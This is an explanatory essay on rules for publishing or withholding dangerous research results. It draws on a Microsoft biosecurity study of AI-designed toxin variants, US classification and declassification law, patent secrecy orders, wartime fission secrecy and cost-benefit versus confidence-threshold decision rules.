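# Default-to-disclosure rules and doubt standards for withholding dangerous research results

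## What a disclosure default is and which decisions it governs

A disclosure default is a rule that researchers publish a result unless someone justifies withholding it. Such rules matter most for dangerous results, meaning true findings, methods, datasets or models whose release could help someone cause serious harm. A fuller version of the rule also makes a named person answer for each decision to withhold and adds a doubt standard, which determines what to do when the need to withhold is uncertain. The best-known model is the US order on classified information, but university groups, companies and journals face the same choice without a government order to follow.

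In late 2023, a team at Microsoft had to decide whether to disclose a dangerous result. Companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for, so that nobody can buy the code for a toxin. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, describes how the team found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as ricin, that the screening software missed. The team worked entirely on computers. The DNA companies needed the finding to repair their software, but it could also have helped someone get a dangerous order past them.

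The major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two, Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on the project, recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast. The team and its partners then tested whether such fixes held for many other proteins, and told DNA synthesis companies worldwide around July 2024. They posted a preprint that December and published in *Science* in October 2025. Wittmann said the team spent much longer than the patch had taken, a year and a half to nearly two years, working out what should go into the paper and how to release it.

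Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit that worked on the project, recalled that some outside experts argued nobody should ever share this kind of information, while others argued nobody could build defences without it. According to The Tech (2025), a newspaper, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

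### Between full publication and silence

The team had more than two choices. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) break a release decision into what to release, when, and to whom. Most of the intermediate options change only one of these.

A team can withhold part of a result by leaving out details. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, sets out eight grades of disclosure for machine learning work, from the idea alone through a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. The further along this scale a team publishes, the less skill a reader needs to use the result. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps actors who can apply the knowledge but could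 not have discovered it themselves. Leaving out the code therefore does little to stop a well-funded state laboratory, but may do a good deal to hinder a moderately skilled individual. This protection also weakens over time, because a paper without code often prompts other people to write it.

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and the AI company OpenAI had guests at a dinner play the review panel of an imaginary technology company deciding whether to publish an AI advance. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, concludes from the exercise that a review can delay a result but probably cannot keep it from the world for good, since another laboratory may reach it within months or years. Delay is useful only to the extent that people build defences in the meantime. Microsoft's team used its delay this way, following coordinated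 disclosure, a practice from computer security in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can repair it first and the public later, usually by a set date.

Staged release also works through timing, but the developer publishes in steps and watches the effects of each before taking the next. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generates text. It first held back the full model. In May it released a larger version than before and, as Lawfare recounts, announced that it would share two even larger versions with a limited set of partners working on countermeasures. Some commentators applauded and others accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

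Vetted access limits who can see sensitive material. The Microsoft team settled on it for its most sensitive material, which IBBIS now holds. Researchers who request the material give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication. AI companies do something similar with whole models. The law firm Cravath (2026) describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let more than 40 organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model before full release to find and patch weaknesses in their software.

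Finally, a team can announce that a result exists and keep the method to itself, as Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did in December 2026 with weaknesses they had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This gives defenders a reason to act, but it can also help attackers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) points out in *Information Hazards* that showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to replicate it. An adversary looking for a way to do harm has many avenues to search, and an announcement narrows them down. Visible secrecy can make this worse, because people infer that whatever someone is hiding must be valuable.

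### The three parts of the rule

The default determines the starting position and who has to argue for changing it. Under a disclosure default, the Microsoft team would start by planning to release everything (paper, data, code), and anyone who wanted to withhold an item would have to show what harm its release would add. Under a secrecy default, the team would start by planning to release nothing, and the journal's reviewers would have to argue for releasing each detail.

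What happened was a mix of both, since the authors left sensitive details out of their manuscript and the reviewers asked for some of them. The 2025 paper included a good deal of information that the 2024 preprint lacked. Alexanian credits this to the authors asking, for each kind of data, whether making it fully public would change the risk at all. Often it would not, and the item could be published.

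Three kinds of material were harder to clear for release. Alexanian thought that a list of the altered protein sequences might make life "a bit easier" for someone who meant harm. Adding a record of which sequences the screening had caught might help such a person more, and the finished code might help more still. Each of these judgements came with a "maybe", and a doubt standard is a rule for deciding in such cases. If the team could withhold material only when the need to do so was not in significant doubt, the bare list would arguably have to be published, since the tools that produced it were already public, and the code would be a closer call. If doubt counted in favour of caution, access to all three would stay restricted, as the team chose. The choice of standard can therefore decide the outcome even when the facts are the same.

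The third part of the rule assigns responsibility for withholding. In the Microsoft case, the authors settled on the three tiers together after long discussion, and a committee decides who gets access. Under a strict version of the rule, one named person would give a reason for withholding each tier, and a biologist who thought the sequences should be public would know whose judgement to challenge. IBBIS does part of this by giving rejected applicants a list of reasons and inviting them to write back if they think the reasons are wrong.

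A disclosure default also has to define what counts as publishing. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that few AI researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can run, and that they often omit the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication. A laboratory that only posts papers could honestly say that it publishes by default. To have any effect, the rule has to apply separately to each thing a project produces.

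A disclosure default also applies only once someone has a result, so it doesn't cover the decision whether to seek that result. Many participants in the 2019 exercise thought this earlier decision mattered more, because it is easier to shape a project at the design stage than to contain its output afterwards.

### What openness is for, and what can go wrong with it

The case for publishing by default is that other people can check published work, reuse it and use it to defend themselves. The need for checking is why *Science* was reluctant to publish a paper nobody could reproduce. The National Academies' *Open Science by Design* (2018) calls openness and sharing fundamental to the progress of science, and traces the point back to the first journals of the 17th century. Participants at a 2025 workshop on computational biology, recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and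 Computational Biological Research* (2025), listed countermeasures against natural and deliberate threats among the benefits of open science.

The defensive benefit of disclosure depends on the field, however. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure favours defenders when a good fix exists, the fix is cheap to distribute, and defenders would not otherwise have learned of the problem. Software flaws often meet these conditions, but a method for making a virus that no vaccine can stop does not.

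The remaining benefit is accountability. Shevlane and Dafoe list better monitoring of scientific investments and greater civilian control of science among the non-security benefits of publication. They leave these benefits out of their framework, and warn that publication could still be right on balance even where it makes misuse somewhat more likely.

The opposing concern is what Bostrom named an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, however harmful, but is still broad enough to cover both the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a review that gives away the end of a film. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not show that anyone should withhold it. Bostrom writes that in many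 cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the dangers of ignorance are often greater.

A decision about release should be based on added harm, which is the harm publication causes beyond what would have happened if the team had withheld the result. Publication adds little to what some attackers can do, because they would have found the result themselves or got it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe don't extend this reasoning to the excuse that another research group will publish soon anyway, because every group in a field could say the same. Instead, they want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

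### Two errors, one of them nearly invisible

A team can err by publishing a result it should have withheld (a harmful release) or by withholding one it should have published (a needless withholding). The strongest reason to fear a harmful release is that nobody can undo it. Many participants at the National Academies workshop stressed that dissemination is "instantly global and permanent". A team that has needlessly withheld a result can still publish it later, but only if someone reconsiders the decision.

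But people notice a harmful release far more often than a needless withholding. A harmful release can end in an attack, an inquiry and a paper with the authors' names on it, though not always, since an attacker has no reason to cite sources. The losses from a needless withholding are harder to see. A screening tool stays a little worse than it could have been, a mistake in the analysis survives because no outsider saw the data, and another team spends a year finding the same thing. The people who bear these losses don't know about them, and those who do know are mostly the ones who decided to withhold. Hagendorff describes the same difficulty for researchers, who find restricted knowledge hard to study because not much can be known about what is not public. Whittlestone and Ovadya call for a more thorough investigation of the harms of reduced openness.

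Members of the Microsoft project have talked about such costs, which is rare. James Diggans, whose company Twist Bioscience makes DNA to order, noted after publication that the AI tools in the study were already two years old, and wondered whether the defences would look as good against newer ones. Alexanian said that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the team's paper much more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, because it contained data. She thought the earlier papers had often left data out for fear of information hazards. If she is right, caution about details had made it harder to persuade the people who needed to act.

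This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show that needless withholding is more common or more harmful than wrongful disclosure. But it explains why somemight want a rule that favors disclosure. Reviewers who expect blame for wrongly releasing a result, but not for wrongly withholding one, have a reason to withhold whenever they are in doubt. A doubt standard counters that incentive. It is much harder to decide how strongly the standard should favor disclosure when the possible harm is enormous and permanent.

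### Reasons that have nothing to do with safety

Organisations also withhold results for reasons other than safety. A company may want to stay ahead of a rival, a laboratory may find a result embarrassing, or a contract or privacy law may forbid release. Some of these reasons are good, but organisations can present them as safety concerns. Bostrom's term "information hazard" makes this easy because his typology includes competitiveness, intellectual property and embarrassment hazards. A firm may use the term correctly and mean only that a competitor would profit.

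Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that AI laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, which is partly why they wanted established processes for publication decisions. Bostrom writes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders for whom access to secrets is the main source of power.

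Two features help distinguish safety reasons for withholding results from commercial ones. A safety reason should weaken once the danger does, while a commercial reason lasts as long as the competitive advantage. The IBBIS arrangement, for example, includes provisions for releasing the material when the risks subside. A safety reason also does not depend on whether the recipient is a competitor. If the worry is misuse, a trustworthy scientist at a rival company is as acceptable a recipient as one at a university, so a laboratory that would share with the university but never with the rival probably has another reason for withholding.

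Withholding often has both a safety motive and a commercial one. A company that withholds a trained model may sincerely fear misuse and also welcome the advantage over competitors. A disclosure default for dangerous results need not forbid trade secrets, but the person who signs off on withholding should have to state which reason would be enough on its own.

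## Publication as the default compared with secrecy as the default

A default in a publication rule can settle who has to justify a decision and what happens to a result when nobody makes one. A laboratory that puts the whole burden of argument on people who want to withhold may still publish very little, because someone has to write the paper, clean the data and get the co-authors to agree. If nobody does this work, the result stays unpublished, so a manager who is nervous about it can postpone the meeting instead of refusing publication.

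The US Freedom of Information Act, passed in 1966, makes disclosure the default mainly by requiring agencies to justify withholding a record. They must release it unless it fits one of nine exemptions. CBS News reports in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* that Congress has since required agencies to show a concrete, foreseeable harm before they withhold many records. But the Act works mostly on request, so agencies usually don't release records that nobody asks for.

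A policy of disclosing results by default needs a deadline. The result goes out on a fixed date unless a named person has signed a reason for withholding it. Many security researchers work this way, publishing software flaws after 90 days whether or not the vendor has fixed them. The release also has to happen without anyone's further permission, which is the difficult part.

### How strongly a default steers a choice

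People are more likely to choose an option when it is preselected. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of intervention. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, when there are two options, people choose the preselected one about 27 percent more.

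Effects varied widely around this average. Several of the 58 studies found no significant effect, and two found a negative one. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, or as the status quo. White (2021) notes in *The Limits of Defaults* that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early, famous studies did.

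White reports that in one of those early studies, on organ donation, 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default and 42% when not donating was the default. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% of them donated. Nearly all of the gap came from people who never got round to opting in. If researchers mostly want to publish and just don't get to it, requiring a decision by a certain date might get almost as much published as automatic release would. If the people deciding would rather withhold, requiring a decision will only produce a written refusal.

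Defaults may have weaker effects in research and government than in these studies. A new employee who accepts a preselected pension plan risks little and answers to nobody, whereas an official who releases a document may have to answer for it and can usually override the default by stamping the document. Staff also know what their superiors want, so if a laboratory's written policy favours publication but its managers visibly prefer caution, researchers will take the managers' preference as the recommendation.

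### The US order on classified information

Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set four conditions for classification, the government's formal decision to make information secret. All four must hold:

- An official with the authority to make such decisions makes this one.
- The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
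- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information may not classify it. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or error, to spare an organisation embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the office that oversees it issued new guidance under it.

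Because the order covers only information under government control, it generally does not apply to a dangerous discovery that a biologist makes in a university laboratory with a private foundation's money. Where the order does apply, it bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This protects most of science but gives little protection to dangerous results. A finding about how a virus escapes a vaccine, for example, could be basic research and still clearly relate to national security.

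The order sets time limits so that secrecy ends even if officials do nothing. When officials classify something, they must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If they can't settle on an earlier one, it ends after ten years, or up to 25 if they judge the information sensitive enough. No information may stay classified indefinitely. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification on 31 December of the year they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed".

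Several provisions limit the automatic release of dangerous results. Agency heads may exempt information from the 25-year rule if its release would clearly and demonstrably help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, or would reveal current vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. Key design concepts of such weapons are also exempt at 50 years. An agency needs the approval of an interagency appeals panel to keep something secret beyond 75 years. Automatic release therefore applies less to knowledge that stays dangerous than to old diplomatic cables and war plans.

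The presumption also changes once information is classified. An official must show expected damage to classify it. After that, under the order, information that still meets the standard is presumed to need continued protection, and a senior official has discretion to decide whether the public interest outweighs the damage in an exceptional case. Deciding not to classify a document also doesn't publish it. The document stays in an ordinary file until someone requests it or takes the trouble to release it.

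### How automatic declassification stalled

President Clinton introduced the 25-year rule in 1995. In practice, agencies reviewed records for material they could exempt before releasing them. A file often contains information from several agencies, and each wants a say, so a reviewer who finds another agency's information has to refer the file to that agency. According to the National Archives' *Bi-annual Report on Operations of the National Declassification Center*, agencies had reviewed hundreds of millions of pages, some more than once, but archivists could not act on the results because reviewers had missed referrals and made other mistakes. Presidents also added grounds for delay. David (2013) traces three to the 1995 order and four more to its successor, and Obama's order kept all seven, some in modified form.

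Obama set up the National Declassification Center to clear the backlog by the end of 2013. After eighteen months, the Center had finished less than 5% of some 400 million pages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. A year later, the Center's slides, *Releasing All We Can, Protecting What We Must* (2012), put the total at about 408 million. The final count was 352 million, after staff corrected their figures.

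The biggest delay came from checking for nuclear secrets, which two laws of the late 1990s required agencies to do, typically page by page. On any given day, more than 140 reviewers from other agencies were working at the Archives. In December 2013 the National Archives declared the backlog retired. By then all 352 million pages had passed the quality check, 130.3 million had completed every stage of processing, and 77.3 million had been released to the public. The Federation of American Scientists gave a higher estimate of 128 million pages on the public shelves, which still left well over half of the backlog unavailable to readers.

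Much of the material in the queue did not need protection. The Center declassified and released 92% of the first 18 million pages it reviewed. The rate later fell to 61% of the documents that had completed all processing by mid-2013, so the early batches may have been the easy ones. By either figure, most of the processed material had stayed secret past its date because the paperwork was unfinished.

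The problem continued after the deadline. The National Declassification Center's *New Records Released 2025 Second Quarter Release List* (2025) covers 304,179 pages that completed processing from January to March 2025, whereas the Center averaged about 8 million a quarter during the drive of 2010 to 2013. One quarter may be unrepresentative, but the staff is small. Agencies reported the equivalent of 390 full-time employees working on automatic declassification across the whole government, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The same office took part in White House talks on reforming the system, but the talks produced no new policy.

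The queues are also long outside the Archives. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that an Air Force notice of August 2026 mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, and in October the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) warns that records on the attacks of 11 September 2001 are nearing their 25-year date. The Board, which advises the president and Congress, wants early release of a 7,000-word summary of the al-Qaeda material in presidents' intelligence briefings from the three years before the attacks.

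Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, mainly blames the referral loop. The Archives cannot declassify another agency's records, so it sends them back to that agency, which may send parts on to several more. Obama's order contains a remedy that makes disclosure the default. If an agency fails to answer a referral from the Center within a year, its information in those records becomes declassified.

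Requests for particular documents work the opposite way, because a document stays secret when the agency misses its deadline for responding. A requester can ask for a review and, if that fails, go to the interagency appeals panel. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports more than 1,200 appeals waiting there, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that appeals routinely take more than a decade.

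This history suggests that each additional party with a right to review a laboratory's results will slow their automatic release, unless a party that misses the deadline loses its right to object. Someone also has to prepare the material in advance, or the release date will pass and the result will remain unreleased.

### Fundamental research in the 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology through open science. In 1982, the Pentagon's objections led to the withdrawal of about a hundred unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. President Reagan settled the dispute in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over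 federally funded fundamental research, agencies are to classify it, and they may impose no other restriction unless a statute provides for one. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, including George W. Bush's in November 2001.

The directive makes it harder for officials to restrict research informally. An agency that is uneasy about a university project has to meet the full conditions for classification or leave the research unrestricted, and it is supposed to consider whether to classify before it awards the grant. Researchers can therefore know the terms before they start. The drawback is that the directive provides few options between classification and unrestricted publication. Researchers have to set up any intermediate arrangement themselves, such as the one for Microsoft's toxin data, which combined a public paper with vetted access to the details.

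The directive also covers only fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly. This excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Because the rule protects work already headed for publication, it does not encourage companies to disclose methods they ordinarily keep secret.

### Information that is born secret

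Nuclear weapons are the main subject on which American law makes secrecy the default. Congress created the category Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, with a revised definition, when it replaced the Act in 1954. The category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without any official having to classify it. It stays restricted until the government removes it from the category. On its face, the definition covers even a weapon design that a physicist works out at home from published textbooks.

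The default here is secrecy in both senses. The information can be released only if the Department of Energy determines that publication would pose no undue risk to the common defence and security, and it stays secret if the department does nothing. The 25-year rule does not apply. Officials have nonetheless released a great deal under the Act, including much of the reactor physics behind civilian nuclear power, so a secrecy default need not stop a field from growing when a government has its own reasons to want it to grow.

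In 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on the principles of the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked them out from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. In March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication, a very rare step in American law. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

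The injunction lasted about six months, and during that time other people set out to reconstruct Morland's findings. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret.

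Warren's comparison of the errors is hard to fault if the article would have brought another country closer to a hydrogen bomb, but expert witnesses disagreed about whether it would. By suing, the government also revealed that Morland's account was accurate enough to be worth suppressing. If one journalist could assemble it from open sources, a government with a weapons programme could too, and by the time the case went to court, printing the article would probably have done little additional harm.

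### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 falls between these regimes. The patent office normally publishes applications and grants patents, so disclosure is the default. But according to the Federal Register (2025), the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold both publication and the patent whenever the head of an interested agency believes publication would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this power covers inventions the government neither owns nor controls, while the order on classified information does not. In a note on the 2018 figures, the Federation adds that the government has not released the criteria it currently uses.

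A secrecy order expires after one year. According to BlueIron's *How long does a Secrecy Order remain in effect?* (2024), an agency can renew it for up to another year by giving notice that the national interest requires it, and can do so again the year after. On paper, this is much shorter than the ten or 25 years for classified information.

The patent office's figures, which Steven Aftergood collects in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show that the annual limit has little effect. At the end of fiscal 2020, 5,915 orders were in effect. Over the next four years agencies obtained 629 new ones and the office rescinded 73. Those changes account for exactly the 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, so virtually no order seems to have expired. In fiscal 2021 the office rescinded none. New orders rose from 125 in 2023 to 356 in 2024, and the Navy obtained almost half of the 2024 orders.

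*National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an online essay, reports 6,543 secrecy orders in effect for fiscal 2025, with 102 new and 30 rescinded. The video *Your patent sucks* gives the same total and reports 18 orders that year on private inventors with no government connection.

These totals can't show how many of the orders deserve to continue, since the inventions are secret. Some surely do. But an expiry date does little to limit secrecy if the agency that wanted it can extend the order with a notice and never has to justify it again. A laboratory with a one-year limit on withholding results would have the same problem if the person who chose to withhold a result could renew that decision each year without a new justification.

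### The physicists who stopped publishing

The best case for secrecy comes from scientists whom no law required to keep quiet. In January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons can split uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then working at Columbia University in New York, realized that if each splitting nucleus released spare neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and somebody might be able to build a bomb. Germany had the physicists to build one. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was likely to look for the same neutrons, and raised the possibility of withholding such results.

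In March two teams at Columbia, one led by Enrico Fermi, found the neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy and thought the danger remote, but gave way to his colleagues. The teams sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish who had been first, and asked the editors to delay printing them. Szilard's allies wrote to physicists in Britain, who were willing to cooperate.

Joliot's group refused, and its decision ended the restraint for everyone. It had already reported the neutrons in *Nature* in March, and in April it replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had carried news of similar work. On 22 April the group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split nucleus, which was too high but made a chain reaction look entirely feasible. The Columbia papers had also come out by then. Within days, German physicists alerted their government to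 the military possibilities, and the education ministry in Berlin called a meeting on uranium for 29 April.

The second attempt to withhold fission research went better. By the spring of 1940 Europe was at war, and Fermi and Szilard had found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, so it could slow neutrons down in a reactor. At Szilard's urging, they did not publish the result. But in June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley still announced the discovery of element 93, a step on the way to plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then organised a committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it advised which to hold. Authors kept their submission dates, so withholding a paper did not deprive them of credit for a discovery, and many of the papers appeared after the war.

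Withholding Fermi's graphite figure may have mattered a good deal. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941, and his result made it look unsuitable, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied on heavy water instead and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Its heavy water came mainly from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies attacked repeatedly. If the *Physical Review* had published Fermi's figure, Bothe's mistake would have been obvious. The case fits unusually well with Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that publication most helps those who could use a result but have not found it themselves.

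Historians disagree about how much the secrecy over graphite mattered. Some German physicists did suspect the impurities, and army officials seem to have preferred heavy water partly because very pure graphite would have cost too much. Germany also committed far less money and industry to the work than the United States did. Withholding did little to keep the idea of plutonium from German physicists, who reached it on their own in 1940. It also drew attention to the American work. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

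Even so, this secrecy default probably did more good than harm. Unlike the later born-secret law, it covered one narrow subject, was run by physicists who knew the work, and ended. It also depended on circumstances that few fields can count on. Only a handful of laboratories could produce the results, most of those still free to publish were on the same side of a war, and Joliot's laboratory had dropped out when Germany occupied France.

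The table sets these regimes side by side.

| Regime | Default | Who decides | Standard | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Disclosure before classification, continued secrecy after it | Official with classification authority | Reasonably expected damage that the official can identify or describe | Usually 10 years, up to 25; exemptions allow longer | Agency, then interagency panel |
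| NSDD-189 | Disclosure of federally funded fundamental research | Funding agency | Same as for classification | None of its own | None of its own |
| Freedom of Information Act | Disclosure on request | Agency that holds the record | One of nine exemptions | Deadline for the agency's reply | Agency, then federal court |
| Atomic Energy Act | Secrecy from the start | Department of Energy, for release | No undue risk from publication | None | Court, if the government seeks an injunction |
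| Invention Secrecy Act | Disclosure until an agency objects | Head of the interested agency | Publication "detrimental to national security" in that person's opinion | One year, renewable each year | Secretary of Commerce |
| Fission committee, from 1940 | Secrecy for sensitive fission papers | Physicists advising journal editors | Possible military value | In practice, the end of the war | No formal route |

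## How a doubt standard decides uncertain cases

The 2009 order on classified information contains two doubt rules, which Obama restored after the previous administration had dropped them. Section 1.1(b) covers whether to classify at all. If officials have "significant doubt about the need to classify information, it shall not be classified". Section 1.2(c) covers the level of secrecy, which depends on whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security (Confidential), serious damage (Secret) or exceptionally grave damage (Top Secret). An official with significant doubt about the right level must choose the lower one.

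The rule on whether to classify has two limits. It does not "amplify or modify the substantive criteria or procedures for classification", so officials still ask whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage that they can identify or describe. The rule does not require them to find that damage is likely or certain. It works like a tiebreaker for an official who has applied the ordinary test and still can't tell whether the information meets it. The rule also creates no rights that a court can enforce, so someone suing for a record cannot win by showing that the official who classified it was in doubt.

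The order defines 47 terms, including "damage to the national security", but not "significant doubt". Its conditions for classifying information also don't mention what the public would gain from that information. A laboratory that borrowed the rule would have to decide for itself what counts as significant doubt and whether to weigh the public benefit.

### What the doubt is about

Reviewers could have different doubts about withholding the Microsoft project's list of altered toxin sequences. One might doubt that anyone would use the list to hurt people. Another might accept that someone would try, but doubt that the attempt would do much damage. A third might expect a serious attack but doubt that withholding the list would prevent it, because the tools that produced it are public.

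A team can almost never be sure whether a paper will lead to harm, because it can't know what strangers will do with it. If that doubt counted as doubt about the need to withhold, the team could hardly ever withhold anything. People separate the two kinds of doubt when they deal with other risks, as when a homeowner thinks the house probably won't burn down but has no doubt about needing fire insurance.

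Doubt about whether withholding a result would work is a better reason to publish it than doubt about the size of the harm. The harm could be much larger than the reviewer's best guess, as well as smaller. But if attackers will have the result anyway, keeping it from everyone else protects nobody, regardless of how severe the attack is.

### The cost-benefit rule and the confidence test

The standard way to combine these uncertainties is to compare expected harm with expected benefit. Let *p* be the probability that publication causes added harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding, with *H* and *B* in the same unit, such as lives. Compared with withholding, publishing has an expected net value of *B* − *pH*. A team should therefore withhold when *pH* > *B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/*H*.

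In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Douglas gives a simplified example of a scientist deciding whether to study how a flu virus could become able to spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. The expected benefit is 2,500 lives and the expected harm is 5,000, so on these numbers the scientist should not go ahead.

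Under a confidence test, by contrast, the team withholds only when it is sure enough that publication would cause added harm, for example when *p* is at least 0.7. This is a natural way to turn "not in significant doubt" into a number, but it leaves out both *H* and *B*. In Douglas's example, a scientist using this test would go ahead, because 5% is well below 70%.

The table compares the two rules in two invented cases, and then changes one assumption in the first.

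| Case | *p* | *H* | *B* | Expected harm | Cost-benefit rule | Confidence test at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely but severe | 0.05 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | Withhold | Publish |
| Likely but mild | 0.75 | 5 | 4 | 3.75 | Publish | Withhold |
| Unlikely but severe, with a 90% chance that attackers get the result anyway | 0.005 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | Publish | Publish |

In the severe case, a team using the confidence test publishes a result whose expected harm is five times its benefit. In the mild case, the same team withholds a result that would have done slightly more good than harm. On average, the first mistake does 40 units of net harm, while the second loses a quarter of a unit of net benefit.

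The imbalance is built into the test. A threshold of 0.7 matches the cost-benefit rule only when *B*/*H* is 0.7, or when the harm is about 1.4 times the benefit. For most dangerous results, the possible harm is many times the benefit, so the break-even probability is far below 0.7. The test departs further from the cost-benefit rule as the possible harm grows.

Douglas distinguishes what makes a decision right from the procedure people should use to reach it. Calculating expected values takes time and expertise, and people make biased estimates, so a simpler test may still get closer to the right answers. Douglas considers a test close to a doubt standard, in which people treat research as free of risk unless there is a clear and present risk of misuse, and do the full calculation only in hard cases.

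Reviewer bias is the stronger argument for a confidence test. Suppose a result has a probability of harm *p* of 0.2, a harm *H* of 10 and a benefit *B* of 4. Expected harm is 2, which is less than the benefit, so the team should publish. A reviewer who fears blame might triple the probability to 0.6, get an expected harm of 6, and withhold. Under a confidence test with a threshold of 0.7, the same reviewer would correctly publish, because even the inflated probability is below the threshold.

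A high threshold for withholding results helps only if the people deciding overstate the danger. Hagendorff warns that scientists may instead play down risks in order to publish and promote their work. Douglas also considers the possibility that people generally understate the probability of extremely bad outcomes, which would be a reason to give those outcomes extra weight. A high threshold therefore makes more sense for an official who gains nothing from disclosure than for authors who want a paper in a good journal.

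### How much harm publication adds

The third row of the table shows how much the answer depends on whether attackers could get the result without the paper. The original figure of 5% applies if they have no other way to get it. If there is a 90% chance that they would get it anyway, publication makes a difference only in the remaining 10% of cases, so *p* falls to 0.005 and expected added harm to 5. The answer changes once that chance passes 80%.

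The same discount has to apply to the benefit. If there is also a 90% chance that defenders would get the result anyway, *B* falls from 10 to 1, and withholding is again the better choice. So a team that shows attackers have other sources must also show that defenders need the paper more than attackers do.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes this comparison mathematically for AI models that could serve both attack and defence. Well-resourced attackers can steal a model, copy its behaviour or use a foreign equivalent, while many defenders can't. In the paper's baseline, such attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for an adequate substitute and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, there is about a 39% chance that an attacker still lacks a substitute and a 50% chance that a defender does. If the AI model is equally useful to both, releasing it immediately adds more to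 defenders' expected capability than to attackers'.

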